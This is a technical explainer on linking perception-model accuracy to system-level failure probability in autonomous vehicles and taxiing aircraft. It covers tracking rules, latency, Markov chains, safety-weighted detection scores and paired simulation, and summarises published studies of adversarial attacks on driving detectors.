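If the tracker needs three detections in a row, a single miss in the middle frame prevents it from accepting the pedestrian in time, so even scattered misses matter. A then leads by at least three points in every row, compared with almost nothing to three points when the tracker needs only one detection. The engineers therefore need to know the tracker's settings before they dismiss B's extra misses as isolated.

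Loosening the rule can make a system's reports less accurate. When He and colleagues removed all the later checks from one tracking system, it found 127 or 128 of 180 crossings by mostly hidden people instead of 114 or 115. But the share of its reports that matched a crossing on their list fell from about 96% to 77%. Most of the unmatched reports corresponded to recorded movements that the list left out because the person had barely passed the line, and counting those raises the share to about 94%. In a car, a looser rule could also let through false detections, which might cause unnecessary sudden braking. Accepting any three detections out of five may be a reasonable compromise, since it tolerates any two misses.

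The rule for dropping an object protects pedestrians the car is already tracking. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle, where the tracker loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses and five more misses lead to a crash. Independent misses at B's rate would practically never produce 14 in a row, so only persistent failures matter in this situation.

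Losing an object can delay a car's response for longer than the object was missing. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) made the vehicle ahead disappear from the car's perception for more than 0.4 seconds. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as new and braked 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the highway runs ended in a collision. Piazzoni and colleagues found a similar problem with a pedestrian crossing the car's path. Their simulated detector found the pedestrian in every frame, which would give it a per-frame score of 100%, but the tracker kept failing to link the detections to earlier frames, so the car couldn't estimate the pedestrian's speed. As the chance of losing the track approached 50%, the car stopped braking for the pedestrian.

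Better detection may also make no difference if the rest of the system fails anyway. In another of their tests, with a pedestrian standing in the road, the simulated car failed even when its perception was perfect.

### What 100 milliseconds cost

A takes 100 milliseconds longer than B to return a result. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) includes detection time among its safety criteria because a later detection leaves less time to react and fewer possible manoeuvres. The effect of the delay is easy to calculate for a car that brakes in a straight line.

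A car travelling at speed $v$ that brakes with constant deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. At 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, that is 14 metres. During a delay of $\Delta t$ the car covers a further $v\,\Delta t$, here 1.4 metres. If it would otherwise just have stopped in time, it now hits the pedestrian at

$$v_{\text{impact}}=\sqrt{2\,a\,v\,\Delta t}=\sqrt{2\times 7\times 14\times 0.1}\approx 4.4 \text{ metres per second},$$

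or about 16 km/h. Because of the square root, even short delays are costly. Ten milliseconds would already mean an impact at 1.4 metres per second.

The delay causes a collision only if the car has between 14 and 15.4 metres left when B's result arrives. With more distance, the car can stop with either detector. With less, it hits the pedestrian with either, but faster with A. With 10 metres left, it hits at 7.5 metres per second with B and 8.7 with A. If these distances were spread evenly between 10 and 50 metres (an invented range), the delay would cause a collision in 3.5% of encounters, which is slightly more than A's biggest lead in the table when one detection is enough.

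A delay can also leave a detector with one fewer usable frame. If the car processes ten frames per second, A's result for the fifth frame arrives after the car must start braking, so A has only four chances to B's five. With independent misses, A would miss 66 encounters in a million ($0.09^4$) and B 25, making A the worse detector despite its better score. If A is blind in 4% of encounters and B in 7%, the lost frame makes almost no difference, because a blind detector misses every frame in the encounter.

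Confirmation also takes time. At ten frames per second, waiting for two more detections after the first delays braking by 200 milliseconds. The car covers 2.8 metres in that time, so a car that would otherwise have stopped just in time hits the pedestrian at 6.3 metres per second. A faster detector would shorten this wait if it allowed the car to process more frames per second.

Some systems have a fixed time limit. The small research cars in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) drive at only 1 to 2 metres per second, but the limit is still 33 milliseconds for the network and 100 milliseconds for the whole process from image to motor. A's extra delay alone would use up all 100 milliseconds. A test can include such a limit by counting late results as misses, and Volk and colleagues describe a video-surveillance measure that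 does this. To compare A and B fairly, the engineers should measure the delay on the car's own computer and look at the slowest frames as well as the average.

### Why fooling the detector may not fool the car

The same questions arise when an attacker causes the misses, but most researchers test attacks only on the detector. For *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues narrowed 9,748 search results to 1,125 candidates, and then to 21 papers that examined whether an attack made the whole vehicle fail.

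The 2023 study by Wang and colleagues shows how much a detector's error rate can differ from the failure rate of the whole driving system. They reproduced published attacks that hide stop signs from a detector and filmed the altered signs on a real road from 45 metres down to 4. For each of nine distance ranges, they measured how often the detector missed the sign. They then used these rates in a simulation of a complete driving system, with tracking, planning and control, at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The most effective attack succeeded against the detector 71.2% of the time, but no attack caused a stop-sign violation in ten runs per setting.

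The car always started tracking the sign while it could still brake in time. At 30 mph, it needed about 15 metres to stop. Under one attack, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames taken 15 to 20 metres from it, which was enough for the tracker.

The 71.2% also overstates the attack's effect because it is an unweighted average over nine distance ranges. In five of them, all beyond 20 metres, that detector didn't find the sign even when it was unaltered. The average over the four nearest ranges is 35%.

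Wang and colleagues then designed an attack that took into account the car's braking distance and the changing size of the sign in the camera image. Violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. A partial version of this design raised the success rate against the detector, averaged over all distances, by only three points, from 71.2% to 74.2%. But at the distances that mattered for braking, the success rate rose from 33.1% to 54.7%, and at 25 mph violations went from none to nine out of ten runs. So a car that withstands the older attacks may still be vulnerable to an attacker who knows how it brakes.

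The absence of violations under the older attacks is also only limited evidence of safety. With no violations in ten runs, the Wilson interval for a single setting extends to a violation rate of 28%. The simulation also assumed that missed detections were independent from frame to frame within each distance range. If the real misses came in long streaks, the tracker would probably have lost the sign more often. One of the older attacks did cause violations at 35 mph when the car braked at 3.4 metres per second squared instead of 6, in 20% to 50% of runs depending on the tracker's settings.

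The same study also tested attacks that hide pedestrians, and those results are more relevant to a pedestrian brake. An older attack led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs on average, and the system-aware version in about 82%. The older attack's rate ranged from zero to 100% depending on the detector and the speed. The stop-sign results therefore don't show that a carmaker's tracker will protect pedestrians.

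### Cars that remember what they have detected

In the later study of commercial cars, in which nearly all the attacks failed, Wang and colleagues also tested how long the cars keep a sign in memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory, far longer than ordinary tracking would have kept it.

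To estimate the effect on an attack, they divide the approach to a sign into $m$ stretches, each long enough for the car to detect and store the sign. If an attack succeeds on each stretch with probability $x$, then

$$P(\text{sign stays hidden})=x^m, \qquad P(\text{false sign appears})=1-(1-x)^m.$$

If a car remembers every sign it detects and an attack has a 50% chance of success on each of five stretches, a real sign stays hidden 3% of the time, while a false one appears 97% of the time. One published hiding attack succeeds against the detector 56.8% of the time on average, but its estimated success rate against such a car, based on measured rates at each distance, is only 6.6%. For another attack, the estimated drop is from 87.1% to 45.1%.

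Like $0.09^5$, these estimates multiply the probabilities for each stretch, which assumes the stretches are independent. If an altered sign exploits a weakness that persists all the way to the car, the sign could stay hidden on every stretch as often as it does on the single stretch where hiding it is hardest. In the example with a 50% chance of hiding it on each stretch, that would be 50% instead of 3%.

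The road tests have limits too. The researchers repeated each combination of attack, sign and car only three times, and an attack that failed all three times could still have a true success rate of up to 56% by the Wilson interval. They also drove at 5 mph for safety. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed, but less than four seconds at 30 mph. Driving slowly gave the cars many more chances to detect the sign at least once, so the attacks might work more often at normal speed.

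These cars can store a sign for that long because signs don't move. An emergency brake that stored a pedestrian detection for a minute would often react to somebody who had already left the road. It has to discard pedestrian detections much sooner, so it can't rely on one early detection as these cars do with signs.

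## Calculate the effect on system failure probability

Counting misses over five frames is enough when the detector's output doesn't affect later frames, but in most systems it does. If a taxiing aircraft misjudges its heading, it turns, and the camera takes the next picture from a different place. The same error can be harmless in the middle of the taxiway and serious at its edge, so an analyst has to track the vehicle from step to step.

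A network with millions of parameters is too complex to analyse together with a vehicle. Analysts therefore usually represent the camera and the network by a table of their errors. They combine this table with a model of the controller and the vehicle, and compute the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

### From a table of errors to a Markov chain

The table is a confusion matrix, with a row for each true situation and a column for each possible output. Each cell counts how often that output occurred in that situation, and dividing the count by its row total gives a probability. In the invented brake example, A has 91% detected and 9% missed in the "pedestrian present" row, and B has 88% detected and 12% missed. The "no pedestrian" row is empty, so the carmaker can't calculate how often the car would brake unnecessarily.

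A Markov chain is a list of states with the probability of moving from each state to every other in one step. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there. For the tracker that accepts a pedestrian after three detections in a row, the states are zero, one or two detections in a row, and "accepted". Until the tracker accepts, each frame from detector A moves it one state forward with probability 0.91 and back to zero with probability 0.09.

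| After frame | Zero in a row | One | Two | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 91.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 8.2% | 82.8% | 0% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 8.2% | 7.5% | 75.4% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 8.2% | 7.5% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 7.5% | 88.9% |

The last row matches the earlier result for this rule, in which A fails in 11.1% of encounters and B in 15.5%. The row above it shows that if A loses a frame because it responds more slowly, its failure rate rises to 17.9%. Programs called probabilistic model checkers do this arithmetic for chains with far more states, which can include the vehicle's speed and position.

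### A taxiing aircraft

Boeing has developed an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading angle. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) sorted these estimates into five positions and three headings and compared them with the true values on 11,108 images. The results for heading were as follows.

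| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The controller treats each estimate as true. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line but heading right. If the network estimates the position correctly (84.2%) but mistakes the heading for left (10.7%), the controller turns the aircraft further right. That happens 9.0% of the time, and a few rarer combinations of errors bring the total probability of turning further right to 9.5%.

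The analysis checks two safety properties. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centre line, where it would be off the taxiway, or more than 35 degrees off course. In the model, an aircraft already heading right breaks the second property if it turns further right.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a runtime check, a set of rules that flags an image when the network's internal values resemble those of earlier mistakes. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after ten failed checks in a row it aborts. The check passed 9,125 images, or 82.1%. The paper gives failure probabilities only in graphs, where they are lower with the check. The failure figures below come from running the paper's published model for nine steps, with the aircraft starting straight on the centre line.

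| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Position accuracy | 62.39% | 65.78% |
| Heading accuracy | 69.99% | 76% |
| Leaves the taxiway | 7.1% | 4.1% |
| Turns too far | 8.6% | 4.0% |
| Either failure | 15.6% | 8.1% |

Accuracy gains of three and six points thus accompany about half as many failures. The drop is largely explained by one cell of the matrix, where the model mistakes a right heading for a left one. This error causes more than four-fifths of the excessive turns in the unchecked model, and its rate falls from 10.7% to 4.8% on the images that pass. An equal gain in average accuracy from reducing a harmless error would have prevented far fewer failures.

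The check rejects 1,983 images, including 840 for which the network had the heading right. In the model a rejection has no penalty, since the aircraft doesn't move while the system takes another picture. The model also treats each new picture as independent, so ten rejections in a row have a probability of about three in 100 million. Glare that spoils one picture will probably spoil the next nine as well, so a real aircraft might abort much more often.

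The absolute figures are not estimates of real accident risk, because the model has only five positions, so a single wrong turn moves the aircraft a long way. The comparison between the two versions is more informative, since both use the same coarse model.

### How small differences accumulate

Small risks accumulate over many steps, as they do over repeated attacks. If a system has an independent probability $p$ of failing at each step, it fails within $n$ steps with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For example, one system might make an unsafe transition in 0.10% of steps and another in 0.13%.

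| Steps | 0.10% per step | 0.13% per step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 12.2% | 2.7 points |
| 1,000 | 63% | 73% | 10 points |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 0.5 points |

A difference of 0.03 percentage points in failure probability per step grows to ten percentage points over 1,000 steps. Over 5,000 steps, the difference nearly disappears because both systems almost always fail. A comparison of failure probabilities therefore has to include the number of steps.

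The taxiing model behaves similarly. After the first few steps, about 2.3% of the remaining runs fail at each step without the check and 1.2% with it. Over 29 steps, the failure probabilities reach about 47% and 27%. The difference has grown from under eight percentage points to about 20, although the check now prevents a smaller share of the failures.

### Precision, recall and formal requirements

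Developers often summarise a confusion matrix with two numbers. Recall is the share of actual pedestrians that a model labels as pedestrians, and precision is the share of its pedestrian labels that are correct. The 91% for A and 88% for B are recall scores. Raising either recall or precision usually lowers the other, since a model that reports pedestrians more readily also reports more that aren't there.

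Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, calculated how this trade-off affects a simulated car approaching a crossing. The roadside may contain a pedestrian, another object, or nothing. The car must stop just before the crossing if there is a pedestrian, must not stop there otherwise, and must never stop earlier. The paper expresses these requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "always" and "eventually", so that a model checker can compute the probability that the car meets them.

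With higher recall and lower precision, the car was more likely to stop for a pedestrian but also for an object or for nothing, so no setting was best for every requirement. Speed also mattered because a fast car makes fewer observations before the crossing point and can change its speed by only one unit per step.

The fastest case shows why the type of error matters as much as the rate. The network labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as an object with probability 2/15 and as nothing with probability 3/15. A car starting at the top speed of ten has to slow down at every step. Both "pedestrian" and "object" make it slow down, but at the last step only "pedestrian" makes it stop. It therefore stops in the right place with probability

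$$\left(\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^9\times\tfrac{10}{15}\approx 0.09.$$

If recall improves by three percentage points because the network makes fewer "object" errors, the probability of stopping rises from 8.9% to 9.4%. If the improvement comes from fewer "nothing" errors instead, the probability rises to 13.0%, a gain about eight times as large.

Precision and recall aren't enough to determine which case applies, since many confusion matrices share the same two values. Badithela and colleagues had to pick one matrix for each pair of values. A buyer should ask the supplier for the whole matrix, preferably one for each range of distances.

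### Working backwards from a safety target

The same calculation can start from an acceptable failure probability and give the accuracy the system needs. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela et al., 2023) does this for a similar car, using a tool based on contracts, which state what each component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees in return. Given the contracts for the whole system and the controller, the tool computes the contract for the missing perception component.

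For the pedestrian case, let $r$ be the detector's recall and $P$ the probability that the car meets its requirement. By trying many confusion matrices, Incer and colleagues found that the controller guarantees

$$P\ge 1.58\,r-0.622$$

for recall of at least 60%. They required $P\ge 0.99(1-0.1d)$ at a distance $d$ between 1 and 10. Combining the two gives

$$r\ge\frac{0.99(1-0.1d)+0.622}{1.58}\approx 1.02-0.063\,d.$$

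At a distance of 1, the car must succeed 89% of the time, which requires a recall of about 96%. At a distance of 5, the required success rate is about 50%, and a recall of 71% is enough.

The factor of 1.58 means that each additional point of recall for pedestrians raises the guaranteed success probability by 1.58 points, so three points raise it by 4.7. For other objects the factor is only 0.068, so three points raise the guarantee by 0.2 points. These are changes in a guaranteed minimum, and actual performance may change by more or less.

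Aviation already sets numerical targets of this kind. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) considers a network that detects "No Entry" signs during taxiing and warns the crew. Losing the warning counts as a minor failure because the pilots are also watching for signs. Guidance allows a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides this allowance among the possible causes, adjusts for the number of signs and the length of a flight, and reaches a target of $2\times10^{-4}$ for the learned component.

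The system has 12 images in which to find a sign, and it confirms the sign after a set number of detections, which need not be consecutive. If the allowed probability of failing to confirm one sign is $2\times10^{-4}$ and misses are independent, the binomial distribution gives the highest acceptable miss rate per image.

| Detections required out of 12 | Highest acceptable miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49% |
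| 6 | 12.4% |
| 7 | 8.3% |
| 12 | 0.002% |

Detectors with the miss rates of A and B (9% and 12%) would both meet the target if the system required six detections, and both would fail if it required seven. The three-point difference wouldn't change whether a detector meets the target under any of the 12 possible rules. Correlated misses could change this, because a detector that is blind to more than one sign in 5,000 fails the target whatever its average score.

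Targets for cars can be much stricter. Oboril and colleagues calculate from German motorway data that the perception error rate must be below $10^{-5}$ to reach a million hours between collisions caused by perception errors.

A requirement can cover several characteristics rather than a single accuracy figure. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) describes an aircraft's collision-avoidance camera by three characteristics, including its horizontal field of view, and searches for the combinations that keep the system safe. When its simplified models replaced the real networks, they produced more near-collisions but preserved the trends in safety, which is encouraging for comparing designs this way.

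A requirement does not have to involve probabilities either. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) return to the taxiing aircraft and first check that it would be safe with perfect perception, which exposes any faults in the controller. They then compute every sequence of estimates that is certain to keep the aircraft on the taxiway. A monitor can compare the network's outputs with these sequences during use. Unlike a recall target, this kind of requirement allows any number of harmless errors.

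### Carrying the uncertainty through

The probabilities in a confusion matrix are estimates, and a chain with many steps magnifies their errors. Suppose the rates of 0.10% and 0.13% per step come from 10 and 13 unsafe transitions in 10,000 trials each. The 95% intervals are about 0.05% to 0.18% and 0.07% to 0.22%. Over 1,000 steps, the first system's failure probability could be anywhere from 38% to 84% and the second's from 50% to 89%. Detecting the difference with 80% probability would take about 200,000 independent trials of each system.

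For larger chains, software can search for the worst and best cases. In the taxiing study, Păsăreanu and colleagues couldn't get this search past $N=4$ (three steps) within two hours, whereas the calculation without intervals took less than a tenth of a second for $N=30$.

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) builds the intervals into the model by giving each transition a range of probabilities. The model checker then computes the lowest and highest chance of staying safe that these ranges allow. The paper constructs the ranges for an emergency brake in three steps.

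1. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, for example of five metres.
2. They compute a confidence interval for the detection rate in each bin. All the intervals have to be right at once, so with 40 bins and 95% confidence overall, each needs a confidence level of 99.875%.
3. They widen each interval, because a detector may do better at the near end of a bin than at the far end. A smooth curve fitted to all the data shows by how much.

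The bin width involves the same trade-off as dividing operating conditions into situations: narrow bins need less widening but contain less data.

The researchers tested the method in a driving simulator, with a common object detector and a stationary car as the obstacle. They recorded 181,000 detection results in 500 approaches at a constant 6 metres per second. The braking system then controlled the approaching car in 500 further runs, starting 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, so the true crash probability was between 62% and 70%.

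The models with widened intervals gave a range that contained the true value at every bin width tested. Without the widening, the range contained it only for narrow bins. The older method treats the measured detection rates as exact, and its results never contained the true value. A carmaker that used it to compare A and B could get precise but wrong failure probabilities for both.

Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain that failure. With 181,000 results over about 210 metres, a five-metre bin holds roughly 4,000. That would be enough to estimate a rate to within two percentage points if the results were independent, but they came from only 500 approaches, and neighbouring frames resemble each other. The braking runs were also much faster than the runs that supplied the data. The wider ranges may have been right partly because they were wide enough to cover errors from problems like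 these, which the method doesn't model.

Wide ranges make it harder to choose between similar detectors. If detector A's failure probability is between 2% and 9% and detector B's is between 3% and 11% (invented figures), the analysis doesn't show which is safer. It can still show that both meet a limit of 15% and that neither is certain to meet a limit of 5%.

### Checking the model in a new environment

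All these models describe the conditions in which their data was collected. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test of whether an interval model still applies in other conditions. An engineer collects new data, works out which error rates are now plausible for each state, and computes the probability that the rates lie inside the old intervals. The median of these probabilities over all states is the method's confidence that the model still applies.

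They tested it on a simulated agent that has to reach a target without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the target's position. When the environment stayed the same, the confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. When they shifted the estimates by 2.45 units or more, the confidence fell to zero. The agent's actual success rate dropped from 100% with no shift to about 50% at 2.45 units, and to below 3% at the largest shift.

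The test clearly detects a drastic change, but milder ones are more likely on the road. Peper and colleagues left out shifts between zero and 2.45 because they couldn't classify them conclusively. The median is also a lenient summary, because the model could be wrong in nearly half of the states without lowering it much, and those could include all of a brake's rare dangerous states. The paper's formal guarantee applies to the most conservative version of the test, which uses the worst state instead of the median.

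The choice of grid can affect the result more than any difference between detectors. Refining the grid from cells of 1.0 unit to 0.5 raised the guaranteed success probability for the same system from 3.6% to 99.98%. A comparison of two detectors should therefore use the same model, grid and amount of data.

### When the assumptions fail

The taxiing study's main stated assumptions are that the images are representative of those the aircraft will encounter, that each is an independent draw, and that conditions don't change over time. Like any other score, a matrix estimated on sunny days doesn't apply to rain. TaxiNet did best on the centre line, probably because most of its training images came from there. The network is weaker when the aircraft has drifted away from the line, which is also when an error matters most.

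Independence is the hardest assumption to defend, because errors tend to repeat while the picture barely changes. Repeated errors make a system less safe than the chain predicts when one detection is enough to prevent a failure, but they can make it safer than predicted when a single error causes the failure. For example, suppose the unsafe rate of 0.10% per step is an average, and all the unsafe transitions happen on one journey in 20, at 2% per step. Over 1,000 steps, practically all of those journeys fail and none of the others do, so the failure probability is 5% instead of 63%.

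An engineer can relax the assumption by adding states. If the chain records whether the detector missed the previous frame, it can use one miss rate after a miss and another after a detection, and the carmaker can estimate both from its ordered clips. Causes that last for a whole encounter, such as fog or a dark coat, need a separate matrix for each condition. The engineer then computes a failure probability for each condition and averages them, weighted by how often each condition occurs in use. Averaging the matrices first would mix good and bad conditions within a single journey, which changes the result from 5% to 63% in the example above.

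## Use simulation and safety-weighted scores to test the link

Engineers can connect the detector to a simulated car and count collisions, which avoids some of the assumptions behind a Markov chain, such as the independence of errors. In this closed-loop test, the detector's outputs change what the car does and therefore what the camera sees next. An open-loop test runs the detector on recordings, where its outputs can't affect the next frame. Open-loop tests need far fewer resources, and engineers can make them more informative by weighting each error by how dangerous it would have been.

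### Why a box too far away is worse than one too near

Many driving detectors output a three-dimensional box for each object. The usual score is mean average precision, which combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds and averages the result over object types. The nuScenes Detection Score, from a large dataset of recorded drives, gives equal weight to mean average precision and to the accuracy of the boxes' position, size, direction and other properties. Both scores penalise a box placed one metre too far away as much as one placed one metre too near. The first error is worse for braking, because the car has less room than its software estimates.

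Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, propose a score that separates the two errors. For each detected object it multiplies two numbers. One is the share of the object's outline, as seen from the car, that the box covers. The other compares distances at the closest, leftmost and rightmost visible corners:

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{3}\frac{d_i^{\text{object}}}{\max(d_i^{\text{box}},\,d_i^{\text{object}})}\right)^{1/3}$$

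Suppose a pedestrian is 15 metres straight ahead and the detector puts a box of the right size 1.5 metres too far away. Each ratio is then about 0.91. From the car, the box looks smaller than the pedestrian and covers only about 83% of the pedestrian's outline, so the score is 0.75. The same box placed 1.5 metres too near would score 1.

The score therefore gives full marks to boxes that could make the car brake too early, and it leaves out pedestrians the detector missed altogether. Liao and colleagues compensate by averaging it with the nuScenes score, which covers both problems. (Anyone who wants to compute the score should take the formula from this paper. The restatement by Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, has a misprint that removes the penalty for distant boxes.)

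### How well the scores predict collisions

Liao and colleagues tested the scores by connecting 12 detectors to an emergency brake in a simulated car park and running each one 100 times. In each run, a pedestrian crossed the car's path, and the car braked fully if the detector reported an object within braking range. The table gives the correlation between each score and the collision rate, ignoring the sign. The intervals are calculated from the number of detectors and are not in the paper.

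| Score | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 0.699 | 0.21 to 0.91 |
| nuScenes score | 0.806 | 0.43 to 0.94 |
| Safety-weighted box score | 0.814 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| Average of the last two | 0.925 | 0.75 to 0.98 |

Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the 12 models are independent. Ten are fine-tuned copies of one network, PGD, and the other two are PGD itself and FCOS3D, the network PGD is based on. The result may not hold for detectors with other designs.

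Even a correlation as high as 0.925 leaves doubt about which of two models a few points apart will have fewer collisions. Under the formula used earlier for artificial and real weather, with the same assumed spread of eight points between models, a three-point lead in the combined score would identify the model with fewer collisions 74% of the time (62% to 90% over the interval in the table), compared with 60% for the same lead in mean average precision. The collision rates are also imprecise. If a model crashes in 20 of 100 runs, its collision rate has a standard error of four percentage points.

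A buyer who looks at only one score can also miss a difference that another score shows. Fine-tuning PGD with a safety-weighted objective raised its box score from 75.4% to 78.5% on average, but its nuScenes score only rose from 50.8% to 50.9%.

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, ran a broader test, with 16 laser-based detectors of eight designs in simulated city traffic. Mean average precision did much better than in the car park. Its correlation with the number of collisions was 0.903, almost the same as for the nuScenes score (0.907), and giving nearby objects more weight raised the figure for mean average precision to 0.955. But half of the 16 models were versions saved halfway through training, included to make sure that the models differed, so a score that did well in this test may still fail to separate two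 fully trained detectors.

### Would the error change the planned path?

Planner-centred scores don't need a rule about which errors are dangerous. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a network on recorded drives to predict where a car will be over the next few seconds. The network makes two predictions for each scene, one from the true objects and one from the detector's. If $p_t(x)$ and $q_t(x)$ are the resulting probabilities that the car is at place $x$ at time $t$, the score is

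$$\sum_t\sum_x p_t(x)\,\log\frac{p_t(x)}{q_t(x)}.$$

The score is zero for a perfect detector and grows as the two predictions diverge. Missing a parked car far off to the side barely changes it, while falsely detecting a car directly ahead changes it a lot. In scenes where this score and the standard ones differed on which detector had done worse, people's judgments matched the new score 79% of the time.

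That evidence concerns human judgement and may not hold for collisions. Schreier and colleagues tried two simpler planner-centred measures, the average and the final distance between the two planned paths. These had correlations with collisions of 0.770 and 0.653, lower than for ordinary mean average precision. They did not test Philion's score, and all their results come from one planner. One plausible reason for the low correlations is that a large change of path can be harmless, as when a car on an empty road slows for a falsely detected object.

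The scores also depend on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) acknowledges this and recommends comparing scores only when they come from the same planner. This restriction matters little to the carmaker, which has a single braking rule and wants to know how A and B would perform with it.

### How hard would the car have to brake?

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express errors in physical units. For a missed object, their measure is the hardest braking that would have been necessary at any moment during the miss. For a phantom it is the speed the car would lose by braking for it, and a third measure gives the sideways acceleration needed to steer clear. If a car approaches an object at speed $v$, the object is $R$ metres away and isn't moving along the road, and the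 system takes $t_r$ seconds to react, the necessary braking is

$$a=\frac{v^2}{2\,(R-v\,t_r)}.$$

The invented car travels at 14 metres per second and processes ten frames per second, with the 0.3-second reaction time that Kaul and colleagues assume. If B misses a pedestrian in three consecutive frames, at 40, 38.6 and 37.2 metres, the necessary braking rises from 2.7 to 3.0 metres per second squared, which is gentle. If B instead misses the pedestrian at 20, 18.6 and 17.2 metres, recall falls by the same amount, but the necessary braking rises from 6.2 to 7.5. The car can manage only 7, so it hits the pedestrian.

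The same formula can account for A's delay. Adding 0.1 seconds to the reaction time raises the necessary braking from 6.2 to 6.8 at 20 metres, but only from 2.7 to 2.8 at 40. The carmaker can therefore use recordings it already has to compare B's extra misses with A's slower response in the same unit for each encounter.

On two public collections of drives, Kaul and colleagues found that between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for criticality. If most errors are harmless, a three-point gap may consist entirely of harmless ones, and there are far fewer dangerous errors to compare. Their filter is deliberately cautious and keeps some errors that would never matter, because it checks whether a collision is physically possible but ignores lanes and road boundaries. They recommend their criticality measures for finding errors worth studying, but say the measures can't replace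 closed-loop tests.

None of this accounts for how badly somebody would be hurt. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the criticality of each missed object by the expected severity of a collision. It gives the worst error in a scene 16 times the weight of an ordinary one, and the second worst four times. If a detector misses one of ten equally critical pedestrians, and the severity is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, its recall is 90% but its safety score is about 0.54. The weights of 16 and 4 are a judgement, and different weights could reverse the ranking of detectors with similar scores.

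### Training on the consequences of errors

If some errors matter much more than others, developers can also train a detector to avoid those. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) did this in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* for a detector that finds other aircraft in camera images so that an autopilot can climb or descend to avoid them.

They first computed the risk of a miss in each situation, given the other aircraft's relative height and climb rate and the time left. They did not simply look for the most dangerous situations. In some, the aircraft will collide whether the camera detects the intruder or not, so detection there is worth nothing. The useful quantity is the difference

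$$w(s)=\text{risk in situation } s \text{ after a miss}-\text{risk in situation } s \text{ after a detection},$$

and it is largest when there is just enough time left to escape. They used $w$ to decide which simulated images to generate for training, and separately added the risk of each error to the training objective.

They then simulated 1,000 encounters, all of which would end in a near mid-air collision (within 50 metres vertically and 100 horizontally) if neither aircraft reacted. Choosing the training images by risk reduced near-collisions by 33% compared with a detector trained on evenly spread images. Changing the objective alone helped only slightly, and combining the two changes reduced near-collisions by 37%.

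The direction of an error can matter as much as its size. In a smaller experiment, Corso and colleagues used a camera to balance a pendulum. When the pendulum leaned 0.2 radians to one side, the controller correctly pushed it back if the estimate was 0.4, but did nothing if the estimate was 0, an error of the same size. Training with the risk term kept the pendulum up for an average of 492 steps out of a maximum of 500, compared with 234 without it.

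The aircraft result is based on three trained networks per method and on aircraft flying in straight lines. The method also assumes that the perception system keeps no memory of earlier frames, which rules out most trackers. It treats false alarms as harmless, which may be acceptable for an aircraft with empty sky around it but isn't for a car being followed closely. Liao and colleagues report a similar benefit from safety-weighted training in an end-to-end driving model, with nearly 30% fewer collisions.

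The quantity $w$ also helps in choosing test cases, because only encounters where a detection can still change the outcome can reveal a difference between A and B.

### Running both detectors through the same encounters

A paired simulation puts A and B, in turn, into the same car and the same encounters. The carmaker could proceed as follows.

1. **Change only the detector.** *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compares perception systems on 155 simulated routes with three random seeds each. The same software steers every car and the same controller brakes, and the researchers count the occasions on which a car should have braked but didn't. In that set-up, though, the brakes respond in the same simulation step as the camera frame, so A's extra 100 milliseconds would cost it nothing. The carmaker has to build in each detector's real delay.
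2. **Repeat the same chance events.** Both detectors should face the same pedestrian, stepping out at the same moment in the same rain. The pedestrian, the traffic and the sensor noise each need their own seed. With a single shared sequence of random numbers, the first difference in braking could change everything that follows.
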